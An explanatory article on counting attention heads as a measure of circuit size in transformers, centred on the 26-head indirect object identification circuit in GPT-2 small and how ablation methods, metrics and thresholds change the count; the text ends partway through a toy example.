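# Counting attention heads as a measure of circuit size in transformers

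## What an attention head is and how heads in a circuit are counted

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. An attention head is a small, repeated part of a transformer that carries information from earlier words in a text to a later one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn trained networks back into algorithms a person can follow. They often take one narrow behaviour of a model, search for the parts responsible, and call what they find a circuit. They commonly measure a circuit's size by counting its attention heads. In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one grammatical skill of the model GPT-2 small to 26 heads.

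Whether the number of heads in a circuit measures how complicated a skill is depends on what a single head can do and how researchers decide which heads to include.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, called the embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its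 own. At any depth, the stream equals its starting value plus everything that earlier layers have added.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each containing an attention layer followed by a feed-forward block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP processes each position separately. The MLP expands the 768 numbers at a position into 3,072 hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down to 768 numbers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to be predicted next, and the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities.

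### One head, step by step

GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model makes its prediction at the last token, "to", which doesn't itself contain the answer, so attention has to move the name there from an earlier position.

A head has two halves. The QK half settles where the head looks. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ at the current position and a key $W_K x_j$ at every position up to and including it. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head dimension, gives each position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1:

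$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The OV half settles what travels. The matrix $W_V$ compresses the stream at each earlier position into a short value vector, the head averages these using the attention weights, and $W_O$ expands the average back to full width. The head then adds the result to the stream at position $i$:

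$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Both formulas omit biases and the normalisation that the model applies before each read. In the example, a head raises the logit of "Mary" if its QK half puts most of its attention weight on "Mary" and its OV half copies names.

The head dimension limits the rank of both products. GPT-2 small divides its 768 dimensions among the 12 heads of a layer, so each head has a dimension of 64. $W_V$ maps 768 numbers to 64 and $W_O$ maps 64 back to 768. Their product $W_{OV}$ therefore has rank at most 64, and everything the head writes, at any position, lies in one 64-dimensional subspace of the stream. Elhage and colleagues note that two heads in a model sometimes have the same attention pattern, which lets more information through. A researcher who counts both heads may then be counting two halves of one operation. Elhage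 and colleagues also observe that a head is larger than it needs to be for small jobs, such as checking earlier pronouns to see whether a text is in the first or third person.

Standard descriptions of attention join the outputs of all the heads end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and showed that the result is a plain sum:

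$$\text{attention layer output}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{12} h(x)_i$$

Heads can be counted because this identity is exact. A researcher can delete one term and leave the other eleven in that layer unchanged. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) treat this modularity as the basis for this kind of experiment. But the heads' importance need not add up the way their outputs do, because heads and MLPs in later layers read the altered residual stream and may respond to it. The effect of removing one head can therefore depend on whether another is present.

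### The size of a head

A GPT-2 with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads. Researchers name each head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Each head has four matrices of 768 by 64, or 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 trained parameters. An MLP has two matrices, and MosaicML lists its hidden width as 3,072 for a GPT-2 of this size. Leaving out biases, that makes 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 parameters, as many as 24 heads or two attention layers.

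The model's heads hold about 28 million parameters and its MLPs about 57 million, which agrees with Elhage and colleagues' remark that MLPs make up two thirds of a standard transformer. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit together hold 5.1 million parameters, slightly more than a single MLP. Parameters are a crude measure of work, but counting only heads leaves out the MLPs, which hold most of these parameters.

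### Finding a circuit and testing it

To define a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are parts such as heads and MLPs, and the edges connect one part's output to another part's input. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, such as completing the sentence above with "Mary". Because the rest of the model is still present when the circuit runs, researchers need a way to switch parts off. This is called ablation, and there are several ways to do it.

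Zero ablation sets the output of part of the model to zero. For example, researchers can zero the output of head 9.6 and check whether the model still prefers "Mary". Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and pointed out that zero is an arbitrary value because later parts may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the averaged output of a head that normally carries the information that the name is "Mary" carried, roughly, only the information that a name was present.

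Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its actual output on another input. In an example from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, the replacement comes from a sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi. Resample ablation differs from mean ablation even when averaged over many replacements. As *The Hydra Effect (2023)* explains, mean ablation inserts the average activation once, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different insertions. For example, if a head writes +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, its mean output is 0, a value it never produces. Later nonlinear parts of the model may react to 0 quite differently than to +1 or −1.

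Activation patching means running a model on one input while overwriting some of its internal values with values saved from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If pasting one MLP's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that MLP carries information about the landmark. Patching can either corrupt heads in a normal run or restore them in a corrupted one, and this choice can change which heads are found. Suppose a later head works only when two earlier heads both supply it with the right signal. Corrupting either earlier head breaks the behaviour, so testing heads one at a time finds both. Restoring only one of them has no effect, so testing that way finds neither. If either earlier head is enough on its own, corrupting them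 one at a time finds neither and restoring them one at a time finds both. The same mechanism can therefore give different head counts even before a threshold is chosen.

Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the patched part. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the change to chosen routes. The researcher replaces one head's output with its output on a different sentence, holds all other heads at their original outputs, and lets the change reach only a chosen receiver. Patching the route from a head straight to the logits, for example, identifies heads that affect the answer directly, rather than those that act only through other heads. In their version, a "direct" route may still pass through MLPs, which the procedure recomputes. An MLP that contributes to the effect is therefore treated as part of the route and left out of the count.

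The usual score in these experiments is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on sentences of this type, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues use this score to define three tests for a circuit. In these tests, $F(M)$ is the full model's average score, and $F(C)$ is the score when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

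- Faithfulness asks how close $F(C)$ comes to $F(M)$. Their circuit fell short by 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.
- Completeness asks whether circuit and model still agree when the same parts are removed from both: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of parts in the circuit. If a model has two duplicate mechanisms and the researcher has found only one, removing that one leaves an empty circuit beside a model that still answers correctly.
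- Minimality asks whether every part $v$ makes a measurable difference in some situation, meaning that there is a set $K$ of other parts for which $F(C \setminus K)$ and $F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))$ differ clearly. With the duplicate mechanisms, each part of one passes the test once the other has been removed.

The term "minimal" can mislead, because a minimal circuit in this sense includes both duplicates even though either would do the job. It may therefore be twice the size of the smallest set of heads that performs the task. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest such set. Faithfulness and completeness can't limit the size by themselves either, since the entire model meets both criteria perfectly.

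The published head count is the length of the list this process produces. Each head counts once, however strongly it contributes and however many token positions it serves. Counting each pair of head and token position separately gives a finer tally. Researchers often leave the choices behind the list implicit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), summarising recent work on ablation, names three such choices that alter the outcome: the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution.

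### Induction heads and previous-token heads

Two kinds of head appear in many circuits. A previous-token head attends one position back and writes information about that token into the current position's residual stream. An induction head, in a later layer, uses that information to continue a repeated pattern. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends to the token after the earlier "cat" and raises the logit of "sat".

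When the model first processes "sat", the previous-token head stores the information there that the preceding token was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches the key containing that information, so the head attends to "sat" and copies it. Because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The simplest version takes two heads, but real models can use more. After fixing a bug that had affected one diagram, Elhage and colleagues reported that two induction heads in their example model also used the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

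Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and increases that token's logit (copying). They proposed that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. Their evidence was strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large ones. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified a separate set of concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words that span several tokens and support tasks such as translating a word. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

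### What the number might measure

A head count is the number of architectural parts in a circuit. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, each with 64 dimensions, and its designers fixed these numbers before training. Computational complexity here means how much distinct work the parts do, which can reasonably be interpreted in three ways.

Circuit size can mean the number of distinct functions that the heads perform. Five heads that all copy names to the end of a sentence perform one function. A single head may also perform several functions. Olsson and colleagues selected heads for literal copying and found that some of them also completed much more abstract patterns.

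Complexity can also mean the length of a full description of what the circuit computes. Miller and colleagues cite a proposal that an ideal circuit should balance faithfulness and completeness against this length, which varies widely between heads. One head's OV half, written out over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, is a table of about 2.5 billion entries. If the head simply copies, one sentence describes nearly all of the table, but a head that stores thousands of unrelated associations has no such short description.

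Finally, complexity can mean the least machinery that could do the task, regardless of what a particular trained model uses. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, compare the head to a logic gate and ask for the minimum number of heads that can compute a given function. They prove that a model with one attention layer and no MLPs needs exactly $k$ heads to decide whether a string of $k$ bits contains an odd number of ones. This minimum depends on the task and the architecture, whereas a figure such as 26 also depends on the trained network and the experiments run on it. The open question is which of the three quantities, if any, increases with the number of heads.

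## The indirect object identification circuit and its 26 heads

Indirect object identification, or IOI, means completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary". A reader can find the answer without any grammar by listing the names so far, dropping the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because it has a short solution. The circuit they found in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, and much of the difference between three steps and 26 heads comes from redundancy and from how they decided which heads to include.

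They built their test sentences from 15 templates, with either name first, and filled in 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, all single tokens. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, though, so the model often gave other words substantial probability. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) had GPT-2 small continue 300 similar prompts and counted a success only when the first word was the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7% of them, but failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. The 26 heads therefore account for a preference between two names, measured on sentences that may differ more than they appear to.

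### How the answer reaches the last word

The circuit's work happens at three places in the sentence: "went", which follows the first "John", then the second "John", and finally "to".

At "went", two previous-token heads write that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", two groups of heads detect the repetition. Three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while four induction heads attend to "went" because the information stored there matches "John". On ordinary repeated text, an induction head would raise the logit of "went". Here, later heads use its output as a pointer to the position of the first "John" and as a sign that the name has occurred before. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the output comes to serve as a pointer.

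This information is at the second "John", but the model makes its prediction at "to". Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) move the information there. From "to", they place on average 0.51 of their attention on the second "John" and write what they read into the residual stream. The name movers, in later layers, compute their queries from that stream. The S-inhibition heads' output makes them attend less to "John", so they place on average 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two negative name movers lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against large losses when the model is wrong.

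The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a normal sentence but pasted in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from an altered one. Putting random names in the same pattern keeps the position information correct and makes the name information irrelevant. Swapping "Mary" and the first "John", while leaving John as the one who gives the drink, keeps the name information correct and reverses the position information. Combining such changes gave six conditions, with these average logit differences:

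| Name information | Correct position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A sum of two effects fits the six numbers with an average error of 7% of the normal score:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for correct position information and −1 for reversed, while $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for correct, random or reversed name information. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Reversing the position information alone makes the model prefer "John". The position seems to be relative, because putting a longer prefix before the sentence only changed the score from 3.56 to 3.57.

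The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it in their outputs reduced performance at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but keeping its position reduced performance less than 8% as much. Including the two previous-token heads that the induction heads depend on, nine heads in three classes mainly supply one fact: where the repeated name first occurred, while the four S-inhibition heads carry two signals.

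### How the count reached 26

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, adding heads to the list at each step. They first used path patching on each head's direct path to the logits at the token "to". Replacing 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and replacing 10.7 or 11.10 sharply raised it. They selected the heads whose effects stood out and gave no numerical cut-off at this stage.

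To check that the first three heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. This simulates the head attending only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative heads, which brought the list to five, scored 98% when the sign of the OV matrix was flipped, compared with an average of 12%.

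They then looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which brought the total to nine heads. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

Four more heads, bringing the list to thirteen, affected the score through the values of the S-inhibition heads, meaning the content those heads read at the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", and heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went". Wang and colleagues tested all four on random tokens repeated in the same order, so that grammar could play no part. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 ranked among the top three of all heads for attending to a token's earlier occurrence, and 5.5 and 6.9 ranked among the top five for the induction pattern.

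Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, affected the score through the S-inhibition heads' keys, which help determine where those heads attend. Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are less clean. Head 0.10 attends to the first "John" but also to words in between, and it doesn't show the duplicate-token pattern on random tokens. Head 5.8 gives "went" less than 0.1 of its attention. Wang and colleagues counted 0.10 as a duplicate-token head and the other two as induction heads, and suggested that all three amplify the position signal. The fuzzy heads appear in an appendix, so the heads in the main text add up to only 23.

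The induction heads in turn depend on heads 2.2 and 4.11, which affect their keys at "went". On random text, these two heads attend to the previous token more strongly than any others in the model. Together with the three fuzzy heads, they brought the total to 18.

Wang and colleagues found the last eight heads by checking for missed copies. They knocked out all three name movers at once and expected the behaviour to break, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the first path-patching experiment on the damaged model. Several heads that had barely mattered before now contributed most of the answer. The negative name movers had become less negative, and one of them, 10.7, now helped. The backup name movers are the eight heads outside the other classes whose direct effect in the damaged model exceeded 2%. Wang and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and say the exact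 selection hardly changes the circuit's behaviour. A threshold of 1% or 4% could therefore have given a total other than 26 with much the same test results.

The eight backup name mover heads are grouped by their measured effect on the output after the ordinary name movers are knocked out, but they don't all do the same thing. Four behave like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to "John", the wrong answer, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

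The table lists all 26 heads. Its last column shows how much each head changes the circuit's score in the minimality test, as a percentage of the full model's score of 3.56. These percentages are calculated from the scores Wang and colleagues list for each head.

| Class | Heads | Number | Effect of one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 3 | 6–10% |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | 2 | 22–26% |
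| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 | 5–22% |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 3 | 13–37% |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4 | 7–32% |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | 2 | 12–27% |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | 8 | 1–12% |

Each head's effect depends on which other heads have already been removed, and Wang and colleagues chose a separate set to remove for each head, so the effects are only roughly comparable. But the backup heads make up almost a third of the count, and apart from heads 7.3 and 9.6, the seven heads with the smallest effects are all backups. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 have effects just above 1%, while the fuzzy head 0.10 has an effect of 30%.

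### Thirteen heads or twenty-six

All 26 heads pass the minimality test, but only because its standard is low. A head passes if removing it changes the circuit's score by at least 1%, up or down, when a favourable set of other heads is already missing. For example, with heads 9.9 and 10.0 missing, removing head 9.6, which copies the right answer, raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller, "naive" circuit of 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two heads each from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token classes. It is more faithful than the full circuit. Its score differs from the model's by 0.1, whereas the 26-head circuit's score falls short by 0.46.

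Of the 13 heads left out of the smaller circuit, two are the negative name movers, which pull the score down. When Wang and colleagues removed both from the larger circuit, its score rose to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. Eight more are backups, which do little while the name movers are working. Faithfulness measures only the distance from the full model's score, not whether a circuit includes heads of either kind. A researcher who used faithfulness alone would have reported the 13-head circuit, because it is more faithful than the 26-head one.

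Wang and colleagues preferred the 26-head circuit to the naive circuit because of its completeness. The full model keeps nearly all of its score without its name movers, but the naive circuit has no other heads that move names to the output. The researchers compared each circuit with the full model after removing ten random sets of heads and after removing each class of heads in turn. The naive circuit often scored far below the model, while the 26-head circuit stayed close to it.

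Wang and colleagues then built sets one head at a time, at each step choosing from a random sample the head that mattered most. This search found disagreements of up to 3.09 between the 26-head circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of the sets contained only five heads, 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. The naive circuit did about equally badly. The completeness tests therefore favour 26 heads over 13 when researchers remove heads at random or by class, but the hardest test doesn't separate the two. The tests also show that the model has some way of doing the task outside the 26 heads. Because the sets mix several classes, Wang and colleagues couldn't tell what was missing from the circuit.

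Some of the reported scores are also hard to reconcile. A gap of 0.46 between the model and the 26-head circuit implies that the circuit scores 3.10, but the list of minimality results starts from 2.62 for the same circuit, which would be 74% of the model's score instead of 87%. Taken at face value, that list also implies that the circuit scores 2.11 without its name movers, while the model scores about 3.4 without them, a sizeable gap for a test the circuit is supposed to pass.

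All the MLPs kept running during these tests. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLPs one at a time. Knocking out the first reversed the sign of the logit difference, while knocking out any other had little effect. But knocking out all eleven later MLPs at once brought the score to −1.1. As a group, those MLPs are as necessary as any class of heads, but the count of 26 includes none of them. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role to later work.

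The evidence for what the heads do is stronger than the evidence for their exact number. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. It did so only 0.4% of the time when the extra sentence mentioned John instead, so the added text alone doesn't explain the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

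### What later studies confirmed and revised

Later work has mostly confirmed the connections between the classes. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) used a different method to trace the inputs of heads on 100 IOI prompts. Among earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads were the strongest input to the name movers' queries. Their median rank as inputs to the keys was tenth, as expected if they influence which name the name movers attend to without changing how the names themselves are represented.

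Later work also supports the classes, though less clearly. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, reasoned that two heads with the same function should be interchangeable. For each pair of heads in the circuit, they swapped the QK weights and, separately, the OV weights, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then scored groupings from −1 to 1, with a high score meaning that heads are closer to their own group than to others. The published classes scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28. They list the circuit as 18 heads in six classes, which matches the original circuit without its eight backup heads, though they don't say they left those out. They also had agents built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 work out the heads' roles, but the model could already list the IOI circuit from memory, so the agents' agreement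 with the original study is weak confirmation.

An automated search can give a low head count because it misses heads that the behaviour needs. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) found that edge attribution patching, a fast way of scoring connections, failed to recover all four S-inhibition heads when it had to return a small circuit, because their individual scores were low. Yet when Wang and colleagues removed all four from their circuit, its score fell to 0.24. A hybrid method recovered all four by first keeping a generous set of candidates and then pruning it.

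Recent work has revised Wang and colleagues' description of the backup name movers as heads that take over when the name movers fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually changed the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 from their normal values to those for the opposite answer, and measured what later heads contributed at each step. If the later heads were only a reserve, their contribution would stay flat at first and then jump. In seven of the ten circuit heads examined in layers 10 and 11, it instead rose roughly linearly as the name movers' signal weakened. On this view, these heads already counteract the name movers in the intact model, and ablation only removes the signal they were counteracting.

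Only four of the eight original backups follow the pattern. Two showed no clear response, and two are in layer 9, where the intervention can't reach them. Ahmad and colleagues also label 11.6 a backup, though it isn't one of the original eight. The strongest response came from 10.7, a negative name mover, and was seven times that of the next head. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, at least some backups belong in the count because they take part in the normal computation, though their part is small.

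Other researchers doubt that the head is the right unit. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes the IOI circuit as a blueprint that shows which heads matter but not what their computations mean. The paper splits the model's weight matrices into smaller components and identifies several that show induction behaviour on the same sentence about Mary and John.

The most direct challenge to 26 as a measure of size is *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different definition and looks for the smallest set of heads that can switch the model's answer. The paper uses pairs of prompts that differ only in which name occurs twice, and replaces the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those from the other prompt. A set qualifies if the model then ranks the other prompt's answer higher in more than 90% of 2,048 pairs. In GPT-2 small, none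 of the 144 heads qualified alone or in pairs, and the smallest set that did has three heads.

The count of three measures how few heads are enough to control the outcome, so it doesn't correct the count of 26. The experiment changes heads only at "to", so it can't count the heads that detect the repetition earlier in the sentence.

He and colleagues also repeated the experiment on five models that differed only in their random seed. All five solved the task almost perfectly, and each needed two heads instead of three. With the threshold raised from 90% to 95%, some needed two and others three. In one of these models, the number at the higher threshold went from two to three and back to two over the second half of training, while its accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

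## How ablation, thresholds and redundancy change the count

Wang and colleagues counted 26 heads in the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), while He and colleagues counted three because they asked a different question, namely how few heads can switch the answer. Even for the same question, researchers can get different lists of heads, and so different counts, depending on what they put in place of an ablated head, which reference sentences they use, how they score the result and how large an effect must be to matter.

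### The settings of an ablation

Miller and colleagues break an ablation experiment down into six choices. Researchers choose the type of unit, such as heads or single neurons, whether to ablate whole nodes or only the edges between them, the replacement value, and the token positions. They also choose whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

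The faithfulness score of the 26-head IOI circuit changed when researchers measured it again under different settings. The published figure of 87% comes from mean ablation of whole heads, with each head kept only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Resample ablation gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole heads. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. Ablating edges instead of heads raised them substantially, and the median was well over 100% when the researchers ablated edges and took token positions into account. Yet that version best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, which specifies connections and positions as well as heads.

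Measured faithfulness also depends on the sentences used. Wang and colleagues computed their averages from about seven reference sentences per template, and Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily as they used more. The circuit also scored higher on sentences that name the repeated person first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

The order of the arithmetic also affects the faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences, then expressed the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit scores 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so faithfulness is 100%. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. This second method also gave substantially higher scores on the IOI sentences. Scores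 for single sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The IOI circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual sentences.

These scores affect the head count because researchers use them to decide when to stop adding heads. A researcher who measures 60% will probably look for more heads, while one who measures 120% has no reason to and may instead look for heads that lower the score.

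The replacement value can even change the task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because the Tracr compiler wrote it into the weights. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its one working attention head uses the edge from the input only to learn the tokens' positions. Zero ablation deletes that information, so the circuit must include the edge. Resample ablation substitutes the edge's value from another input, which carries the same position information, so the circuit works without the edge.

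Earlier automated searches seemed to fail on this model because researchers searched with resample ablation but checked the results against the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the search and the check, and made all three search methods ablate edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

In the IOI experiments on GPT-2 small, mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, while zero ablation removes it, so the circuit must also include the components that supply it. A longer list of heads under zero ablation may therefore reflect a larger task.

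### What automated searches return

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC that turns the search into a fixed procedure. It starts with the whole model as a graph and works back from the output. At each node, it cuts one incoming edge at a time by replacing the signal on that edge with the signal from a different sentence. It then compares the predictions of the full model with those of the reduced graph using the KL divergence, which is zero when both give every token the same probability and grows as they move apart. The cut becomes permanent if

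$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the graph before the cut and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the graph after it. The researcher sets the threshold $\tau$. It limits the damage from each cut, but not the total damage from thousands of cuts.

On 50 IOI sentences from one template, ACDC with a threshold of 0.0575 left nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26. Conmy and colleagues say these nine are enough to perform the task, though their paper is inconsistent about whether the nine include previous-token heads. With a threshold about 14 times lower, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. This larger circuit included both negative name movers, but also heads outside the 26, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The second search also treated each head's queries, keys and values separately, so the threshold wasn't the only difference between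 the two searches.

A second task, docstring completion, allows a closer comparison of size and performance. A model with four attention layers and no MLPs has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. Researchers had already found a circuit of eight heads by hand, and Conmy and colleagues compared it with three ACDC circuits. They found two of these using the KL divergence and the third by maximising the logit difference.

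| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, logit difference, threshold 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Found by hand, eight heads with all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Found by hand, main connections only | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

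The circuit with 34 edges has a logit difference of −1.7, so on average it ranks a wrong argument above the right one, even though five of its six heads are also in the circuit found by hand. The two ACDC circuits with positive logit differences have about three and eight times as many edges.

Changing the replacement value had a large effect here too. When Conmy and colleagues repeated the search that had produced the 98-edge circuit, using zeros as the replacement value, ACDC kept 177 edges. The larger circuit performed worse, with a logit difference of about −2.9 compared with 0.32 for the smaller one.

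On IOI, the search agreed less with the published circuit when it used zero ablation instead of resample ablation. The researchers measured agreement by the area under a curve, where 1 means perfect recovery and 0.5 is no better than guessing, and ACDC's score fell from 0.87 to 0.54. On two models compiled with Tracr, however, zero ablation gave perfect recovery and resample ablation didn't, a difference that Miller and colleagues later explained.

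The score also determines which kinds of head a search can find. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference on IOI, it never found the negative name movers at any threshold, because removing them increases the logit difference. Some small circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. KL divergence penalises changes in either direction, but ACDC still found the negative heads only at very low thresholds. Searching for a circuit that matches the model's logit difference proved unstable. During one search the reduced graph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, so the same edge could look useful at one step and harmful at another.

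*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to search for circuits without repeated ablation. The method splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, then uses fixed equations to follow both parts through the later layers. A head ranks highly if its deviation makes up a large share of what reaches the target. The search takes seconds instead of hours. Because the ranking between heads ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, it can find negative heads that ACDC misses. On IOI, the first pass found all three name movers, both negative name movers and three of the backup name movers. Researchers still have to decide how many of the highest-ranked heads to keep at each pass.

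Their most faithful circuits contained 31.3% of the nodes for the docstring task, 5.5% for a task in which GPT-2 small completes a date with a later year, and 0.4% for IOI. The first two figures correspond to ten of 32 heads and eight of 144, although the published docstring list includes head 1.4 twice and so has only nine different heads. The IOI figure counts pairs of heads and token positions. A 14-token sentence such as the one about Mary and John has 2,016 such pairs, and 0.4% of them is about eight. Much of the apparent gap between this 0.4% and the 18% of heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit (26 of 144) comes from counting pairs instead of heads.

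### Two heads that do the same job

Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer to see how search methods handle two heads when either is enough on its own. Two heads write the values $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, and an MLP computes

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x - y)$$

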